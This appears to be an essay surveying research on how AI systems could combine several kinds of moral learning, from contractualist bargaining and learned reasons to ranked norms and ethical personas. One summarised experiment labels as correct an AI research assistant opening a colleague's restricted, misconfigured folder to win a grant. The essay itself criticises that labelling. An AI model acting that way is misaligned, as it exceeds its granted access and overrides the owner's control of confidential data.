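All four fit her original verdicts, and her answers to the two new questions would leave only one. An advantage of judgements over behaviour is that the learner can choose informative cases instead of waiting for them to happen. But the learner can eliminate only possibilities it has considered. It may have missed, for example, that she might object a little to pushing and a little to using people, or that she might have imagined what the man himself would agree to. If her verdicts come from several mechanisms, as some of the psychological evidence suggests,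 a further case may trigger a different one.

Her answers also depend on how she thinks about the question at the time. If she is asked about pushing the man to save 20 people, she may picture her hands on his back and say no before she has taken in the number. The learner would then infer an absolute rule against pushing, although after a minute's thought she might have said that saving 20 lives justified it.

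## Agents that combine several kinds of moral learning

Suppose a woman goes away and leaves a household robot in charge of her post. Her friends have told it that opening a letter out of curiosity would be wrong, but that it may open a parcel of medicine that needs refrigerating. A robot that can learn only rules might conclude that it may open only medicine, and leave an urgent letter about a gas leak unopened. One that can only weigh benefits against harms might read her bank letters to save her a late fee. One that can only imagine what she would agree to might get all these cases right, but it would have to reason from scratch about every leaflet, and a wrong guess about her wishes would lead it to read something private.

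The main argument for combining several kinds of moral learning is that if people's verdicts come from several processes, a learner with only one process may fit every verdict it has seen and still generalise wrongly to new cases. The premise isn't certain. In the experiments about Hank and his neighbours' doors, only about a third of participants seemed to switch methods. But the others didn't all use the same method, so a learner with only one method would misread some of them too.

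### Could one flexible model learn the mixture?

One objection is that a large neural network doesn't need a separate part for each method. Even if people follow rules in ordinary cases and imagine bargains in strange ones, a single pattern still links cases to verdicts, and a flexible enough model could learn it from examples. Language models learned grammar this way, without a separate grammar component.

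The objection is convincing for cases that resemble the training data. But suppose a model has seen 1,000 verdicts on stories in which the stranger offers Hank less than the damage would cost, all of them to refuse. A property rule and an imagined bargain both predict all 1,000, so the examples give the model no reason to prefer either, but they predict different verdicts once the stranger offers a million dollars. The model might still get the new case right, because language models are trained on a lot of text about consent and negotiation. It might also learn the mixture only superficially, like the models in the kidney study that learned to flip coins but mostly did so in the wrong cases.

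### Choosing a method by its benefit and cost

Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, turn the psychological theory of resource-rational contractualism into a design for AI agents. As in the theory, the agent approximates the agreement that everyone affected would reach by choosing whether to negotiate, imagine a negotiation or rely on an earlier agreement.

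Many of these methods have counterparts in technology or politics. A citizens' assembly is a real negotiation, and a program can simulate one by modelling each person affected and predicting what they would accept. Training on human feedback works like precedent, because the system selects the verdict that best matches earlier ones. A supervising program that checks each proposed action against a list of rules requires even fewer resources.

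The agent should choose the method with the highest expected value of

(gain of person 1 × gain of person 2 × …) − cost of the method

The product of gains is the one in Nash's bargaining solution. The cost can include computing time, storing rules and asking people questions.

Suppose two colleagues share a meeting room and an AI assistant manages the bookings. A rule that gives them half the day each leaves each 4 points better off, so the product of their gains is 16. Subtracting 1 for the effort of applying the rule leaves 15. If the assistant simulates a negotiation instead, it finds that one of them needs only mornings. The gains rise to 6 and 5, so their product is 30. Subtracting 10 for the effort of the simulation leaves 20, which is more than 15, so the negotiation is worth simulating.

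The formula's choice of method can depend on the units used to measure gains and costs. If the negotiation cost 16, it would leave 14, less than the rule's 15, so the assistant would use the rule. If the units were half as large, every gain and cost would double. The rule would then leave 64 − 2, or 62, and the negotiation 120 − 32, or 88. The assistant would switch to negotiation although nothing about the room or the colleagues had changed. Levine and colleagues offer the formula as only one way to state the problem, and before a machine could use it, somebody would have to decide how much effort a given product of gains is worth.

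The agent also has to predict how well a method will work before using it. Levine and colleagues suggest it could learn to do this through reinforcement learning, with a reward for accuracy and a penalty for effort.

### Asking models when to break a rule

Their experiment tested whether instructions could make language models use different methods, and did not use the formula. The models were DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. The researchers developed the instructions on 130 versions of Hank's story. In the easy versions, a stranger offers a trivial sum for serious damage, such as ten cents for pouring concrete down the neighbour's drains. In the hard versions, he offers at least a million dollars for something trivial, such as replacing one flower with a plastic one.

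The main test had 120 easy and 120 hard cases about AI agents. In one hard case, an AI research assistant needs a figure from a colleague's restricted folder to win a $1 million grant for the whole group. The colleague can't be reached, and a mistake in the settings has left the file readable. In the easy version, the assistant is looking for a date for a minor footnote. The folder contains confidential genetic data about patients, and opening it could end the colleague's research at the university.

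| Instructions to the model | Accuracy on easy cases | Accuracy on hard cases | Length of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just answer yes or no | Nearly perfect | Fairly good, but clearly lower | Very short |
| Find the obvious rule and follow it | Nearly perfect | Low | Short |
| Simulate a negotiation | Nearly perfect | Nearly perfect | Longest |
| Choose between the rule and a negotiation | Nearly perfect | Between the two | Between the two |

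The last set of instructions told the model to follow a rule if the case was ordinary or the stakes were low, and to simulate a negotiation if the case was unusual and the stakes were at least moderate. Models mostly chose the rule for easy cases and chose negotiation more often for hard ones.

These scores depend heavily on the researchers' own labels, which they based on what would benefit everyone involved. Under those labels, the right answer was to break the rule in every hard case and keep it in every easy one. In the negotiation instructions, they told models to maximise mutual benefit, treat the result as the moral answer and ignore other ideas about rights or virtue. Near-perfect accuracy therefore shows that the models could apply the researchers' standard, not that the standard is right. Many people would reject it, as most participants in the original experiment about Hank did.

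The cases also can't show that bargaining beats a simple comparison of benefits and harms. In the hard cases the benefits were huge and the harms small, so a model that only added them up would probably have scored well too. The original experiment separated these methods with a question about how much Hank should pay his neighbour, but this one used only yes-or-no questions.

The first row of the table is the most relevant result for the objection about flexible models. With no guidance about method, the models were already fairly accurate, and choosing a method helped the smallest model, o4-mini, the most. Stronger models may therefore need less help of this kind. But the researchers only prompted the models, so nobody knows whether a trained model would choose well without a reminder.

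An agent that behaved as the labels require could also cause trouble in a real office. Models following the negotiation instructions had to assume that everyone had perfect information and that the decision would set no precedent. A real assistant has to guess what its colleague would say, and if copies of it work in thousands of offices, its decision amounts to a policy. Universalization, another method in the grid, might well give the opposite answer, because it depends on what would happen if every assistant opened restricted files whenever it expected the owner to agree.

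Levine and colleagues make a better case with an example in which an AI system relies on consent that people have actually given. A town bans noise after 10 p.m., but every neighbour has agreed to a late party on New Year's Eve. Enforcing the ban would help nobody, but the police may not know about the agreement. An AI system that knew about it and understood the purpose of the ban could advise them to make an exception.

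Gabriel and Franklin, two of the paper's co-authors, suggested in *Fair contracts for artificial intelligence?* (2026) that a modified version of the theory, centred on impartial deliberation, could identify principles for AI and guide efficient moral reasoning. The change would matter most where bargaining power is unequal, as it is for the worker with no other job. Someone who deliberated without knowing whether she would be the worker or the employer would have reason to object to the low wage. But designers would have to decide what impartiality requires, so they would put more of their own moral views into the machine.

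### Rules and reasons in a learning agent

Other designs combine different kinds of learning and settle conflicts in other ways:

| Design | What the agent learns or receives | How it settles conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| Reason-based agent | Learns which facts create which duties | Learned priorities among reasons |
| Several value systems | Learns what each value means and how much each group cares about it | A separate set of weights for each group |
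| Context-dependent credences | Receives the level of support for each moral theory | An average whose weights change with the circumstances |
| Ranked norms | Receives a ranking and learns how to act on it | The higher norm outweighs all those below it |

Tennant and colleagues place approaches to machine morality on a spectrum from fixed rules to pure learning, and find that most existing approaches are near one of the two ends. Learning can adapt as people's preferences change, but it needs a lot of data and offers no guarantees, and an adversary can corrupt what the agent learns. In language models, learning may add only a "safety wrapper" around otherwise unchanged behaviour.

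Tennant and colleagues recommend hybrids, such as an agent that learns freely within fixed safety limits, or one that learns from a reward based on an explicit moral principle. Hybrids are worth trying, though a hybrid can also inherit the faults of both approaches it combines.

For the master's thesis *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, Dargasz (2025) built a hybrid agent that learns reasons. In the thesis's example, a robot delivers parcels across a narrow bridge. People sometimes stand in the way or fall into the river, where they drown unless the robot rescues them. The robot stores reasons as links from facts to duties. "Someone is in the water" leads to a duty to rescue, and "someone is on the bridge" leads to a duty not to push. When the robot can't fulfil both duties, it follows the reason with priority.

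The robot can start without these links. If it walks past a drowning person, a "moral judge" tells it that it had a reason to attempt a rescue, and the robot adds the link. The judge can correct the robot's priorities in the same way. Separate components then carry out the duties. One blocks forbidden moves, such as walking into somebody on the bridge, and another has been trained by reinforcement learning to perform a rescue.

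This feedback includes a reason, unlike a comparison between two answers, so a single correction can cover every later case in which someone is in the water. In simulated bridge worlds, the prototype learned reasons from feedback and acted on them. However, the judge was a program following rules, so the robot never had to learn from people who disagreed or changed their minds.

An order of priority is also a crude way to settle conflicts. If the judge ranks rescue above not pushing, the robot will knock one person into the river to reach another. Dargasz considers this arguably sound reasoning, but many people who object to pushing the man off the footbridge might disagree. Because the order is fixed, the robot would do this even for a 1% chance of saving the swimmer. The thesis discusses as a problem that the approach ignores consequences and their probabilities.

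### Learning the values of several groups

Other designs learn several rewards and then find weights for combining them. *MORAL* (Peschl, Zgonnikov and colleagues, 2022) is an early example. It infers a separate reward from each expert's behaviour, then uses somebody's choices between pairs of the agent's own attempts to set the weights. In one simulated emergency, an agent had to operate a fire extinguisher while six lost people needed an escort. It used 50 demonstrations to learn to value helping people, and 25 choices to learn how to balance this against fighting the fire. After ten choices it already saved everybody, though it spent less time on the fire than it could have. Programs supplied both the demonstrations and the choices.

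That method produces a single compromise. Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, represent different groups' values separately. They assume that people in a society roughly agree on what each value means but differ in how much it matters to them. Their algorithm therefore learns a shared score for each value from people's judgements of which of two courses of action better serves it. It uses people's overall preferences between courses of action to group those who give the values similar weights.

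Suppose a widower asks whether his wife suffered. Some people judging the possible answers put honesty first, and others put his feelings first. A single score for each answer couldn't fit both groups' judgements. Separate scores for honesty and kindness could fit both, if one group gives honesty a weight of 0.9 and kindness 0.1, and the other does the reverse.

| Answer | Honesty | Kindness | Total for the honesty group | Total for the kindness group |
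|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the truth | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Suggest talking to the doctor | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.64 | 0.96 |
| Falsely reassure him | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.07 | 0.63 |

The algorithm now gets both rankings right without averaging them. But it gives each person one set of weights. If the disagreement arises because the same people sometimes apply a rule and sometimes imagine his feelings, sorting them into groups won't help. So the design is better suited to differences between people than to several processes in one person.

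Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested the new method in two simulated worlds. In the first, 15 firefighters had five different ways of weighing professional practice against saving lives at all costs. The groups the method learned matched 96.8% of the firefighters' overall preferences in the test data, compared with 92.2% for an earlier algorithm that the researchers had adapted to produce groups. In the second, 28 people had 14 ways of weighing a car's progress, safety and comfort. The new method matched 90.8% of their preferences using only four to six groups, and the earlier one matched 89.0%.

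These simulated people added up their values as the algorithm assumed, but real people may not. Someone with a strict rule against lying won't accept a lie, however kind it is. The algorithm also learns a separate policy for each group, which doesn't settle what the assistant should do when one decision affects both groups, such as when the widower wants the truth and his daughter wants him spared it.

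A companion paper, *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026), describes a method that also learns from demonstrations. One of its test cases is route choice in a road network based on Shanghai's, where the values are correlated, so it is harder to infer how much weight an individual gives each one. For example, if the fastest route is usually also the most comfortable, a driver who takes it reveals little about whether she cares about speed or comfort.

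### Changing the weights with the circumstances

The weight a moral theory deserves may also depend on the situation. Szabo and Modgil (2025), in *Accounting for Context*, start from credences, which are degrees of confidence in different moral theories. A society's credence in a theory can be the share of people who favour it. The usual method multiplies each theory's score for an action by its credence, adds up the results and picks the action with the highest total. Szabo and Modgil argue that credences from a survey about simplified hypothetical cases shouldn't apply unchanged in a real emergency.

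Their example is a small firefighting robot in a burning hospital in a country under blockade. It can save either the insulin in the left room, which many patients may need if the blockade lasts, or an unconscious patient in the right room. The robot has a credence of 0.6 in utilitarianism, which favours saving the insulin, and 0.4 in a rule about helping people in immediate danger, which favours saving the patient. But it has little time or computing power, so its forecast about the blockade is unreliable.

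Szabo and Modgil represent this by multiplying the utilitarian credence for the left room by 0.1, which gives 0.06. The rule's credence stays at 0.4. Rescaled to add up to 1, they become 0.13 and 0.87. The credences for the right room don't change, because the robot can easily predict that going there will save one person.

If each theory scores the room it favours 1 and the other 0, the insulin would originally have scored 0.6 and the patient 0.4. After the adjustment, the insulin scores 0.13 and the patient still scores 0.4, so the robot saves the patient. Other circumstances can reduce the weight of rules instead. For example, a ban on vehicles in a park deserves less weight when an ambulance has to reach an injured person. The approach resembles choosing a method by its reliability, except that the agent combines the theories' judgements instead of selecting one.

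Adjusting the weights separately for each action has a strange consequence, which Szabo and Modgil prove for a broad class of such methods. An action can lose even if every theory prefers it. In their example, the second theory follows rules in normal situations and calculates consequences in unforeseen ones:

| | Weight for left room | Score for left room | Weight for right room | Score for right room |
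|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always calculate consequences | 0.60 | 1 | 0.13 | 0 |
| Follow rules, calculate if the case is new | 0.40 | 4 | 0.87 | 3 |
| Weighted total | | 2.2 | | 2.61 |

Both theories prefer the left room, but the right room wins because most of its weight is on the theory that uses larger numbers. Szabo and Modgil compare this to Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that holds within every group reverses in the total. They think the reversal reveals the limits of methods that ignore context. It looks more like a reason to change the formula, because a robot with only these two theories has no reason to pick a room that both rank second. The robot could lower the utilitarian score for the insulin to reflect the doubtful forecast, as a careful utilitarian would. The paper is purely theoretical, so it doesn't show how often such reversals would happen.

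### Ranked norms in 98 trolley problems

Designers can avoid averaging by ranking moral norms. *MoralityGym* (Rosen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tests how well agents follow such rankings in 98 small simulated worlds based on trolley problems. In one, a trolley is heading for five people. The agent can do nothing, divert the trolley towards three others, or push a bystander onto the track, which kills him and saves the five.

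The score for each norm runs from 0 to 1. The researchers make the weight of a higher norm so large that even a slight improvement on it outweighs perfect performance on everything below. With two norms, the weights are 200 and 1. The total is the weighted average:

| Action | Avoids personal harm | Limits deaths | Total if avoiding personal harm ranks first | Total if limiting deaths ranks first |
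|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1 | 0.0 | 0.995 | 0.005 |
| Flip the switch | 1 | 0.4 | 0.997 | 0.403 |
| Push the bystander | 0 | 0.8 | 0.004 | 0.796 |

Under the first ranking, the actions come out in the order the designer asked for, but letting five people die instead of three lowers the total score by only 0.002.

Rosen and colleagues compared several ways of training agents. One subtracts a penalty for breaking norms from the reward for reaching a goal. Another maximises the goal reward while keeping the amount of norm-breaking below a limit. The table gives three of their 14 comparisons and includes only the better of the two limit-based methods.

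| World and highest-ranked norm | Single reward with penalties | Limit on moral cost | Goal reward only | Random actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch only; limit human deaths | 0.935 | 0.890 | 0.037 | 0.297 |
| Push or switch; avoid personal harm | 0.931 | 0.704 | 0.413 | 0.467 |
| Push, switch or self-sacrifice; avoid personal harm | 0.996 | 0.849 | 0.192 | 0.955 |

The single reward did best in all 14, which supports the objection that an agent doesn't need a separate component for each kind of moral consideration. But its penalties used the same ranking and weights as the test. The experiment shows that an agent with one reward can follow a mixture of norms once somebody has worked out the mixture. It does not show whether an agent could learn that mixture from people's verdicts.

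Random actions scored 0.955 in the last world, probably because an agent can easily avoid pushing anybody, so a high score there is weak evidence of moral skill. Rosen and colleagues acknowledge that a strict ranking can't represent tragic dilemmas, in which two norms matter equally.

### Written principles and ethical personas

Developers of language models usually combine moral considerations more loosely, by writing principles in ordinary language and relying on the model to apply them. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, object that plain text has no structure to separate lasting values from slogans, or to show how one value supports another. An AI moderator given a vague principle against slurs may ban members of a minority who are reclaiming a slur. Edelman and colleagues propose "thick models of value", which would represent what a value is and why people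 hold it. An assistant might then recognise that a user who asks about health wants vitality and joy rather than the longest possible life.

Edelman and colleagues concede that such models are still mostly theoretical. Text can also partly serve the same purpose if it includes reasons, as Anthropic's current statement of values does. Experiments can test how well a model extends written principles to new cases.

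In *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas*, Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) first trained a small language model, Mistral 7B, only to be helpful, and more than 90% of its answers to harmful requests were unsafe. They then wrote four sets of principles. Three drew on consequentialism, deontology and virtue ethics, and the fourth described an assistant that leaves all ultimate goals to humans. A larger model used each set to criticise and rewrite the small model's answers, for example to a question about how to ruin a colleague's reputation. The researchers trained copies of the small model on 500 rewritten answers and 500 ordinary helpful ones.

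Some copies of the model were trained on many kinds of harmful request. Others were trained only on requests about harassment, or only on requests about illegal acts. On a broad safety test, even the worst of the narrowly trained copies gave unsafe answers about 56 percentage points less often than the original model. A few hundred examples of one kind of wrongdoing therefore changed how the model responded to many other kinds.

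Virtue ethics produced the safest model when the training examples were broad, but consequentialism did when they covered only harassment. A developer who tested only on familiar kinds of request could therefore choose principles that work less well on unfamiliar kinds.

The models also learned more than a general habit of refusing. The researchers asked whether they agreed with 360 statements, such as one about following moral rules even when this does more harm. Models trained on consequentialist answers became more utilitarian and less deontological, and those trained on deontological answers did the opposite. This happened even with narrow training, and none of the models had been trained on such statements. The results were less clear for virtue ethics, which the original model already tended to endorse, and for the subordinate assistant, which often hedged.

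Del Pinal and colleagues explain this with the persona selection model, a theory that language models learn to imitate many characters from human text and that later training selects one of them. A few answers in the style of a consequentialist may be enough to evoke the rest of the character. The evidence comes from one small model, and a model can agree with a statement without acting on it.

If the theory is right, combining several kinds of moral learning carries its own risk. A developer might find that deontological examples work best against misinformation and virtue-ethical ones against cybercrime, and train a model on both. Del Pinal and colleagues warn that the result could be an "ethical Frankenstein" with several half-formed characters, any of which might take over in an unfamiliar case, such as a request about bullying. Training on human judgements could have the same effect,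 since the people who supply them reason in different ways. The researchers haven't tested such a mixture. An agent that stated which method it was using would be easier to check, provided that method had produced its answer.
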